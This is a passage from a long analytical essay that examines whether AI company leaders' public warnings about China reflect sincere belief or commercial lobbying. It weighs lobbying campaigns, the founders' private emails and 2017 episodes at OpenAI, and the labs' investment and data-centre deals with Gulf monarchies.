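OpenAI also gave the two administrations different reasons for the same request. In its 2024 letter it asked for federal regulation in place of state laws, praised President Biden's "landmark" executive order on AI, and said federal agencies had the expertise to manage the risks. By March 2025 Trump had revoked that order. Lehane opened OpenAI's new request with a quotation from Trump's own order, asked for a purely voluntary arrangement, and wrote mainly about the freedom to innovate. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that cares more about replacing state laws than about the reason it gives for doing so. But the 2024 letter also mentioned national security and America's lead, so the reasons did not change completely.

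### The campaigns against regulation

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, also opposed SB 1047. In its letter to the bill's sponsor, the firm warned that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", citing a newspaper article from the previous week (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Most of its objections were about other things, such as the risk of perjury charges and the burden on start-ups. Transformer reports that the firm also paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which made the China argument more bluntly, telling Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urging them to contact their legislators. Fortune (2024) reported the same warning among the arguments of the bill's opponents, who included well-known researchers. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

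Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The next day he ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* with the message "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and a code that linked to a five-point plan. The government was already a Scale customer, as the company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Later in 2025, the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements on Facebook and television about the AI race with China.

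Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, runs the largest campaign. Super PACs are political groups that can spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz backed the network's launch in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The network promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Fortune (2025). One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* quotes the network's leaders saying such laws would "open the door for China to win".

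The network used the same theme in the 2026 elections. American Mission, its arm for supporting Republicans, has spent $16.3 million, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending. One of its advertisements for Chris Gober, a candidate for Congress in Texas, praised investment in American technology as part of the race to beat China but never directly mentioned AI, according to a CNN report carried by KION. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that most AI-related spending in Texas went to candidates who wanted fewer rules for the industry.

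Another part of the network, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rules instead of state ones. In 2026, social media influencers were being paid to promote American AI and warn about Chinese AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relies on WIRED's reporting. It isn't clear from these sums how much was spent on messages about China.

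Whoever wrote an advertisement that mentions China but not AI presumably thought voters cared more about China. We can learn almost nothing from it about what Brockman thinks.

### Anthropic's timing

Anthropic's warnings also tend to come when Washington is deciding something. Amodei published his defence of export controls in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1 and as a new administration was taking over chip policy. In March 2025, Anthropic answered the same White House call as OpenAI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites its submission, along with those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon, to show how thoroughly the industry had adopted the language of national security. In January 2026, Amodei attacked the sale of H200 chips to China as Washington was moving to allow it.

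In May 2026, Anthropic published a paper on China while Trump was visiting Beijing. The company was probably aware of the timing. A president negotiating with China might offer looser chip controls in return for something else, so anyone who wants to keep the controls has a reason to speak up during the visit. Anthropic wants to keep them and has a commercial reason to do so. But a think tank with no commercial interest might well have chosen the same week, because officials and journalists would be paying attention to China.

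If the timing of OpenAI's submission counts against OpenAI, the timing of this paper should count about equally against Anthropic. The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is Amodei's October 2024 essay, because he wasn't answering a government consultation or fighting a particular bill when he wrote it. But even in that essay he called for chip controls, which stood to benefit his company.

### What else could explain the timing?

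DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI the same day. Three days later he ordered his staff to write an action plan. On 6 February the government called for comments, with a deadline of 15 March. Someone who had never thought about China but wanted a tax credit would have had as much reason to mention it that winter as someone who had worried about it for years.

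The request for comments also encouraged respondents to bring up China. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the official page for the replies, says the plan is meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". It is hard to respond to that goal without mentioning China, the country most likely to end that dominance. Officials in the previous administration had been just as preoccupied with China. Transformer cites Axios reporting that every background conversation with Biden's most senior people came back to it.

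Axios (2025) reported that by the May hearing the tone on Capitol Hill had shifted dramatically towards little or no regulation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was simply representing his business and fitting in with the mood. This seems a plausible explanation for Altman's change of mind on regulation. It explains less of what he said about China, because he had been writing about China since the previous summer, before the election.

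The companies had helped to create that mood, however, so their leaders can't fairly claim that they were only responding to Washington. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 and Trump returned to office. Industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between nations. They also linked free development of AI with American values, and several senators then did the same.

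### What would a better test look like?

A better test would start with statements made when the company wasn't asking government for anything. These are hard to find, because OpenAI has been asking some government for something for most of the time since ChatGPT came out. The nearest substitutes are remarks to people who can't grant favours, such as users or engineers, and anything a leader wrote before the company existed.

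The requests to government should also be compared with other statements on the same subject. Suppose a lab mentioned China in 15 of 20 requests and in only 5 of 20 other statements. If the requests were about chips and the other statements were about new chatbot features, the difference in subject could explain the gap.

The other replies to the White House consultation offer a good comparison group. NITRD lists 10,068 replies, many from people and organizations with no AI to sell. Just Security lists the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, among the respondents. Publishers generally want AI companies to pay for the material they train on, so their interest in copyright is opposed to OpenAI's. If publishers and universities mentioned China about as often as OpenAI did, OpenAI's 36 mentions would mostly reflect the question the consultation asked. A much higher rate from OpenAI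 would strengthen the case for salesmanship, although people who build AI for a living might also worry more about China.

Another useful test is whether a company keeps warning about China after it gets what it wanted. In July 2025 the White House published its plan, which backed three things OpenAI had asked for: faster construction of data centres, quicker government purchases of AI and pressure on states not to regulate it. If OpenAI had raised China only to win these policies, it should then have had less reason to mention it, yet it repeated its warnings in August and September. That would be decent evidence of conviction if OpenAI had stopped asking the government for things, but by September it wanted loan guarantees.

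## What have leaders said about China in private?

OpenAI has wanted something from a government almost every time it has warned about China in public, so its public record is a poor guide to what its leaders believe. Their private remarks could be a better guide, because a leader who is pretending has much less reason to keep it up among colleagues than in front of senators.

Private statements are not always candid. A briefing for intelligence officials is secret, but the officials may be able to find money for the speaker's company. An email to a co-founder is more likely to be candid, unless the co-founder is also funding the company.

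The largest body of private material concerns OpenAI and comes from a lawsuit and a magazine article. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and provided much of its early funding, sued the company and Altman, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They had spoken to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and many times to Altman himself, as they explained in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

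### The "A.G.I. Manhattan Project"

In the summer of 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project", according to the investigation that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He made the same claim at several more meetings. After one of them, he told an official that he would follow up with evidence, but he never did.

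Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, quotes an official who looked into the claim and decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Altman says he doesn't recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way. His response disputes the wording without denying that he raised China while asking for money.

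He may have been exaggerating China's national AI plan, which China issued that July. The plan was public and covered AI in general, but it was not a crash programme to build AGI. If he meant that plan, and it was already out, he could have referred the officials to press reports.

Altman was asking for roughly what his colleagues thought they would eventually need, but he had no evidence for the threat that was supposed to justify the request. On 12 July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Brockman that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI then had 55 employees and 600 of the graphics chips that train AI models, and Sutskever wanted 5,000 chips as soon as possible. He estimated costs over the next year at up to $12 million for equipment and another $5 million to $6 million for operating expenses, and he expected hardware spending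 to grow exponentially after that.

The claim may have been sincere even if it was false, since rumours about Chinese laboratories were presumably easy to hear in San Francisco. The failure to follow up looks worse than the original claim. Someone who really believed that China was secretly building AGI would have had good reason to tell American intelligence what he knew and who had told him, and to stop repeating the claim once he found he couldn't support it.

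Altman had earlier made the same comparison about Google. In May 2015 he emailed Musk to suggest "a Manhattan Project for AI", arguing that if somebody was going to build AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do so first. Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman's comparisons with the bomb required a counterpart to the Nazis, which was China when the subject was national security and Google when it was business. Altman may have been adjusting a sales pitch, or he may have sincerely held both worries and mentioned whichever was relevant.

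### The countries plan

The other story from this period is about Brockman, now OpenAI's president. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the lab on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. He suggested that AI labs might form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO.

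Hedley recalls that Brockman didn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking how they could raise more money and win. According to several interviews and records from the time, Brockman then proposed that OpenAI instead profit from the rivalry between governments, including those of China and Russia, perhaps by getting them to bid against each other. Hedley understood the reasoning to be that this had worked for nuclear weapons, so it could work for AI. He was aghast, and says nobody disputed that they were discussing whether to sell Vladimir Putin what might be the most destructive technology ever invented.

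Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, described the aim as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, and so they all end up worse off than if they had held back together. In this case:

1. If its rivals pay OpenAI, a government has to pay too or fall behind.
2. If its rivals don't pay, it can get ahead of them by paying.
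3. So every government pays, nobody gains a lead, and OpenAI has all the money.

Clark added that the scheme "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

Hedley hoped the idea would go away, but several people involved, and documents from the time, indicate that the executives became more excited about it. They discussed the "countries plan", as people inside OpenAI called it, with at least one potential donor. A junior researcher who heard the details at a company meeting remembers thinking it was completely insane. Several employees then talked about quitting, and the executives dropped the plan. The investigation says they dropped it later the same month, although Landymore writes that it took months. In Hedley's opinion, Altman cared more about losing staff than about the chance that the plan would cause a war between great powers.

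OpenAI calls this description of the discussions "ridiculous" and denies that anyone took such a plan seriously, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. The company says that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about frameworks for encouraging countries to cooperate. Brockman says he wasn't serious. The reporters told WNYC Studios about two more defences. One was that this was one of many ideas OpenAI considered for a time, and the other was that its leaders had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it.

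Executives at a company of that size could plausibly have floated a wild idea and dropped it, but it is harder to believe that several employees considered resigning over a framework for international cooperation.

China was supposed to be one of the bidders in the plan. If Brockman was willing to sell AGI to Beijing, he can't have thought that Chinese control of AGI would be a disaster. If he only wanted Washington to worry that he might, he saw fear of China as a way to raise money, and the official thought Altman was using it that way that summer. The resemblance doesn't prove that anyone planned the two together. But the plan is hard to reconcile with the idea that keeping AGI away from China was Brockman's main concern in 2017.

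A version of the story was circulating two years before *The New Yorker* published it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI's leaders had several years earlier "laid out a plan to fund and sell AGI" through a bidding war between governments, according to Miessler's *Podcast Summary*. Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* reports that he had heard this "from multiple people". His account is therefore hearsay, and his informants may have been some of the same people who later spoke to Farrow and Marantz. It shows that the magazine didn't invent the story, but it can't count as independent confirmation.

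### What the founders wrote to one another

The emails contain the best evidence that OpenAI's founders were sincerely worried about China. On 21 July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about China's AI plan, and wrote: "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied the same day that he agreed "100%". He proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and eventually become a "government project", for which he gave the date as "??".

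Neither man was addressing an official or a voter. Musk was reacting to that week's news and was worried about theft, which both Altman and Amodei later asked Washington to help them prevent. Brockman's third step also suggests that talk of government involvement wasn't meant only for the intelligence agencies, since at least one founder expected OpenAI to end up under government control.

But the founders already had other reasons to change course. On 13 July, Brockman noted after a meeting with Musk that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. On 20 July, the day before Musk's email, Sutskever listed "designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks. Musk himself called China "another reason". Disagreeing with Musk would also have been awkward for Brockman, because Musk provided most of OpenAI's funding.

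*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which mainly covers 2015 to 2019, contains no other exchange like this one. The rival the founders feared was Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told him they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

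OpenAI's founders had good reason to watch Google. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the next four, all American universities, had between 20 and 30 each. A sincere person who saw those figures would have worried about Google first. But the emails make Altman's briefings harder to explain. If Altman had heard in 2017 that China had a crash programme to build AGI, Musk was an obvious person to tell. Altman was not on the July thread about China, and none of his emails in the collection presents China as a rival.

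Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, because it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race" to build AGI. The Cold War phrase means that living under communism would be better than dying in a nuclear war. Brockman was probably thinking of racing in general and of OpenAI's public image. Still, it would be an odd slogan for somebody who thought a Chinese victory was the worst possible outcome. Similarly, the charter that Altman sent Musk that April committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with suitable values that came close to AGI first. It did not require that project to be American.

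The collection has large gaps. OpenAI (2024) itself published the China exchange, in a blog post meant to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, and it blacked out a long passage just after Brockman's three steps. Altman was also careful about what he put in writing. In December 2018 he offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but said he would rather not put either in an email, and China was most likely to come up in discussions of those subjects.

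Musk's case went to trial in 2026. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The dispute was about whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's non-profit purpose, not about China. The trial did produce rare direct evidence of a financial motive, though such a motive doesn't rule out a sincere fear of China. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman asked himself that question in his private journal, days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit.

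### How far to trust these accounts

| What the source supports | How the source knows | Interest to allow for | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman told officials about a Chinese AGI project and asked for billions | Accounts of meetings nine years earlier | No obvious commercial one for the officials | Good on the substance, weaker on the exact words |
| The claim was a sales pitch | One official looked into it | The official may want to seem shrewd in hindsight | Good evidence that Altman couldn't support it, but only an opinion about his motive |
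| Brockman proposed a bidding war | Several interviews and records from the time | Hedley opposed the plan, and Clark now works for Anthropic | Strong that executives discussed it, weaker on how serious they were |
| Altman cared more about losing staff than about war | Hedley's impression | As above | Weak |
| OpenAI planned to sell AGI to governments (Aschenbrenner) | He heard it from others | He left OpenAI in a dispute | Weak, except as a sign that the story is older than the article |
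| Musk and Brockman worried about Chinese theft | The emails themselves | OpenAI chose and redacted them during a lawsuit | Very strong on the words, weak as a sample of what they usually said |

Anthropic competes directly with OpenAI and benefits when people distrust Altman. Clark is now a senior figure there, and Amodei, who kept private notes on Altman's conduct, runs it. Sutskever, who compiled memos for the board that fired Altman in 2023, has also founded his own company, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) points out. These interests don't make their accounts false. People who worked closely with Altman and came to distrust him were likely to leave and start competing companies, so there may be few knowledgeable witnesses without an interest. The records from 2017 are valuable because they predate Anthropic.

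Aschenbrenner's interests are different. He became known in June 2024 for *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on how soon AGI might arrive and what was at stake if the United States fell behind (Fortune, 2025). He then started a hedge fund to invest on that view. Because he believes so strongly in the contest with China, he would naturally find a plan to sell AGI to Beijing shocking, and he may have remembered the most shocking version of it.

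The reporters seem to have been reasonably careful. They told WNYC Studios that Altman's rivals had pushed damaging stories about his private life, and that after months of checking they found no evidence for the most serious one. They also said they had found no single conclusive piece of evidence, only a long pattern of smaller episodes. Mowshowitz, who says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic to stay unbiased, thought the article was mostly fair but written to make things look suspicious.

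### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

We know this much about OpenAI partly because its founders fell out and went to court. The emails from that case don't show what the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta privately thought about China. Hassabis appears in them only as someone the others feared. The parts of Amodei's notes that *The New Yorker* has quoted are about Altman. For Meta, the closest comparison is a page of notes photographed at Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate hearing, but those were prepared for use in public.

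So it would be unfair to conclude that only OpenAI's leaders talked about China one way in Washington and another in private. If a lawsuit had exposed ten years of Anthropic's internal email, some of it might look just as bad.

Amodei is connected to the events of 2017 because he hired Hedley, who proposed cooperation. But Hedley's slides aren't evidence of what Amodei thought about China, and it isn't clear that Hedley proposed including China. NATO unites one group of countries against a common adversary, so a body modelled on it could have resembled the coalition of democracies that Amodei called for in 2024.

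### What 2017 can show about 2025

The 2017 material is the most direct evidence of when these ideas appeared. By OpenAI's own timeline, it realized early in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. Altman made his claim about China that summer. One would expect this order from either pretence or motivated belief, since in both the interest comes first. It doesn't fit well with the idea that Altman was worried about China before he had a company to fund, although he may have had such worries without writing them down.

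The material is much weaker evidence of whether Altman meant what he wrote in *The Washington Post* in 2024 or what OpenAI told the White House in 2025. In 2017 he could not show anyone evidence of a serious Chinese rival, but by early 2025 DeepSeek's R1 was publicly available. He could therefore have exaggerated the threat in 2017 and sincerely feared it later.

How much weight the old story deserves depends on how much people change. To use invented numbers, an outsider might think it equally likely that Altman's recent warnings are sincere or a pretence. If a man who is pretending now would have been three times as likely as a sincere one to behave as the officials describe, the chance that he is sincere falls to 25 per cent. If eight years and the existence of a real Chinese industry have made his past behaviour a weaker guide to his sincerity now, so that the ratio is only one and a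 half, the chance falls to 40 per cent. Two people who fully accept the investigation could therefore still differ by 15 percentage points.

Whatever Altman's motives, officials should give little weight to claims about China that he can't document. But they shouldn't discount claims they can check themselves, such as how much generating capacity China added last year, just because he made them.

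Brockman considered China as a customer in 2017, but in 2025 he backed the launch of Leading the Future, which warned about China getting ahead. He may have changed his mind as Chinese AI improved, or he may have found a better use for the same fear. We can't tell which from anything he wrote in 2017 or 2018.

Farrow's impression of Altman, after a year of reporting, suggests a third possibility besides honesty and lying. He told WNYC Studios that Altman tends to work out what the person he is talking to wants and then say he wants it too, and that Altman seems to believe his own optimistic forecasts as he makes them. If Altman is the same about China, he could have meant what he told the intelligence officials when he said it. This is only a journalist's reading of Altman's character, and Farrow was not talking about China. But it would explain why Altman's private conversations are such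 weak evidence of what he believes, since he may be as sincere with officials as with his friends.

More recent private statements would be the best evidence of what leaders believe, especially statements in which a leader had to weigh the argument about dictatorships against money. Amodei wrote one in July 2025, when he told Anthropic's staff why the company might take investment from the Gulf.

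## Do deals with Gulf monarchies contradict the case for democratic AI?

OpenAI had already agreed to help run an enormous data centre in Abu Dhabi when Amodei wrote to Anthropic's staff about Gulf money in July 2025. Altman had argued for "democratic AI" and Amodei for a coalition of democracies, yet both were now dealing with hereditary rulers who ban political parties. Each had to explain this apparent contradiction, and it matters whether he did so before or after the money was on offer.

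### OpenAI's partners in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven monarchies, the largest and richest of which is Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, is connected to much of the country's AI industry. He is the president's brother and the national security adviser. He controls the AI company G42, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also chairs MGX, an investment firm that G42 and the state investor Mubadala launched in 2024. SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* lists him as chairman of a government council on AI. So a lab that wants an Emirati builder or investor will probably have to deal with the official in charge of national security.

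On 15 May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the American and UAE governments unveiled plans for G42 to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE committed to strict measures to prevent chips from being resold or smuggled to people who aren't allowed to have them. The governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and agreed to work together to verify customers' identities.

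A week later OpenAI announced the first project on the campus, Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* and Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project* give the main terms:

- G42 builds a 1-gigawatt cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the networking and security.
- The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.
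- The UAE invests in Stargate's data centres in the United States. OpenAI didn't name a sum.
- The UAE makes ChatGPT available nationwide.

Reuters later put the cost of this first gigawatt at $30 billion. Stargate UAE was also the first deal under OpenAI for Countries, the programme for foreign governments that Altman had promoted in his Senate testimony. OpenAI wanted ten such partnerships to begin with. It described the programme as "rooted in democratic values" and hoped to create a "democratically powered AI network", although its first partner was a federation of monarchies.

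OpenAI and G42 announced a partnership in October 2023, well before Trump's visit and nine months before Altman's article in *The Washington Post*. In February 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to Emirati investors, including Sheikh Tahnoon, about funding a vast expansion of chipmaking. Altman therefore already had a commercial interest in the UAE when he divided AI into democratic and authoritarian kinds.

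The partnership has continued through a war. After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources said that by September Emirati officials were planning to replace most of the single campus with a network of sites across the country, some possibly underground. Two of the sources expected the first phase to go ahead with extra protection from air attack. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

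Altman returned to Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 to sign four more agreements, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. Officials already use OpenAI's models to check food imports against the emirate's rules, but they make the final decisions themselves. Mubadala will use the models to look for investments, and a G42 subsidiary signed a five-year agreement to bring them to government, businesses and schools. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds were also discussing investing in a possible OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

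### Humain and the Gulf funds

Saudi Arabia has its own national AI company, Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign fund. It started in May 2025, during the same Trump trip, with the crown prince as chairman. Nvidia and AMD agreed to supply it with chips, and Amazon agreed to invest alongside it. That November it announced plans for a data centre of about 500 megawatts with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Commerce Department also cleared Humain and G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. By September 2026 Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and planning more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, which it said was on schedule despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

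Humain is a weaker test than Stargate UAE because its main American partners never made democracy central to their case for AI. Nvidia, for example, also wants to sell chips to China.

The Gulf funds, however, have invested in almost all the frontier labs. The table shows some of the rounds joined by MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign fund. The sums are for whole rounds, and the Gulf share is mostly unknown. The MGX entries are from Varghese (2026), *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, and xAI named the Qatari fund among the investors in its round.

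| Lab | MGX | Qatar Investment Authority |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment | |
| xAI | Joined a $20 billion round (January 2026) | Joined the same round |
| Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion round (February 2026), joined a $65 billion round (May 2026) and bought more at the stock market listing (November 2026) | Joined rounds of $13 billion (September 2025), $30 billion and $65 billion |

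MGX has also backed Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind. An investor that owns part of so many competitors can make money whichever of them gets ahead, so we can infer little from its choices about which lab's values it prefers, if any.

### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic's first known refusal of Gulf money came in 2024. The administrators of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, were selling its stake in Anthropic to repay creditors. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, citing national security, CNBC reported at the time.

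It did not rule out Emirati ones. According to court filings, the biggest buyer was a Mubadala-owned company that bought about $500 million of the shares. The Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani bought another $50 million, a stake he now values at about $3 billion (Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*). So Anthropic already had an Emirati state investor more than a year before Amodei's message, although it had not chosen to raise money from one.

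Anthropic also gave up no money by refusing the Saudi bid, since the shares belonged to FTX, the proceeds went to FTX's creditors, and there were other rich bidders. It may have lost some goodwill in Riyadh.

In July 2025 the money would have been Anthropic's own. Amodei told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and both The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* reported on it. The reasoning went roughly like this:

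1. The Middle East has "$100B or more" of capital to invest, and a lab without access to it would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.
2. Accepting the money would enrich dictators. Amodei called this "a real downside" and said he wasn't thrilled about it.
3. But a business can hardly run on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.
4. The greater danger is letting authoritarian governments control the computing power, because they could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies.
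5. Anthropic could therefore take purely financial investment and still oppose large data centres in the region.

Amodei expected people to call this hypocrisy. In the message, as quoted by WIRED, he said he thought a company could consistently favor a rule against something and still reluctantly do it if the rule fails and everyone else does it. He also admitted that investors would gain some influence even without formal power, because a lab that hopes for their money in the next round finds it harder to refuse them. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else, and to refuse if the investors asked for more.

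Amodei's message to staff is one of the most useful private statements on record, because he probably would not have called his future investors dictators if he had expected them to read it. He also didn't persuade himself that they were trustworthy, as motivated belief would most strongly predict. But many of the staff had presumably joined Anthropic because of its principles, so he had good reason to reassure them that the company still had principles.

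The distinction between investment and data centres was convenient because it let Anthropic take the money it wanted and refuse computing power, which Amazon and Google were already supplying. But it rested on a view Amodei already held. In January 2025, when he was writing about China and Anthropic had no Gulf investment to justify, he argued that the balance of power would depend on who had millions of chips.

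In September 2025, less than two months after the message leaked, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority among the significant investors in its $13 billion round. The size of Qatar's stake remained secret, according to bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025). MGX was one of five investors that co-led the next round, which raised $30 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The National's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public after $965bn valuation* (2026) reports that MGX also joined the $65 billion round in May 2026. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that Qatar joined it too.

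Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. MGX told Bloomberg it had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on its stake at the closing price on 19 November, according to Varghese. The shares had fallen 8.5 per cent by the next day's close, based on the price in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Amodei was still right that the investment would enrich the people he called dictators.

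So far Anthropic seems to have kept to the limits in the message. Its announcements of the $13 billion and $30 billion rounds mention no Saudi fund or Gulf data centre. It is not publicly known whether the investors ever asked for a data centre.

### The case for the deals

OpenAI's best argument is that the UAE deal weakened China. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology. If the agreement holds, a rich country with plenty of energy has moved from China's side to America's. Refusing the deal would not have helped Emirati dissidents and might have left G42 buying from China's Huawei. Anyone whose main worry is Chinese power could sincerely support the deal.

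The argument that China would have supplied the Gulf if American companies hadn't depends on what chips China could have sold. Amodei and others defend export controls by saying that they leave China short of advanced chips, and a country short of chips can't easily equip a 5-gigawatt campus abroad. Both claims can be true if China was likely to catch up within a few years, or if the UAE would have settled for worse chips, but anyone who makes both should say which of these they are assuming.

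The security terms address a different worry, that China or some other adversary might get the technology through the Gulf. In its security policy for OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI says nobody will have access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. It assesses the risks of each new model before deploying it and accepts that some may be too dangerous for some locations. It also says it works with the American officials who oversee export controls. Washington also has some leverage, because the UAE will need permission to import later generations of chips.

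The deal should also bring investment to the United States. Emirati money helps pay for Stargate's American data centres, and one of OpenAI's three stated aims for the programme is to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. When China hawks raised security concerns, Sacks called the Gulf investment "hugely beneficial for the United States" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*).

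Anthropic wasn't building anything in the Gulf, so its defence is different. MGX had invested in OpenAI before it co-led Anthropic's round, so Anthropic could not have kept Gulf rulers out of frontier AI by refusing their money. Refusing would only have left it with less money than its rivals. If Amodei is right that Anthropic is more careful than those rivals, that might have made the world slightly less safe. He could still have wanted a rule that stopped every lab from taking Gulf money.

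This is a serious argument, but it has no obvious limit. Every lab can believe that it is the careful one, and the same reasoning would justify a Gulf data centre if investors made it a condition of a large enough investment. Amodei avoided that conclusion in the message only by adding a second principle, about who controls the chips.

Anthropic's voting rules also keep MGX from taking formal control. The company's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These rules don't prevent the influence Amodei described, which comes from Anthropic wanting more money later.

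### The case against them

The UAE and Saudi Arabia seem to be the kind of government Altman warned about in 2024, the kind that spies on its own citizens. Both censor the press and imprison critics. In July 2024 an Emirati court gave 43 people life sentences in a mass trial of dissidents. American intelligence concluded in 2021 that the Saudi crown prince, now the chairman of Humain, had approved an operation to capture or kill the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. China differs in scale and power, because it represses far more people and is the only one of the three that could rival the United States, but none of the three is a democracy.

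G42's history should have worried both Altman and the China hawks. In 2019 American officials told *The New York Times* that ToTok, a popular messaging app with links to G42, was an Emirati spying tool. The app's makers denied it. In January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's connections with Huawei and other Chinese companies. G42 said soon afterwards that it had sold its Chinese investments, and that April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under an agreement about security.

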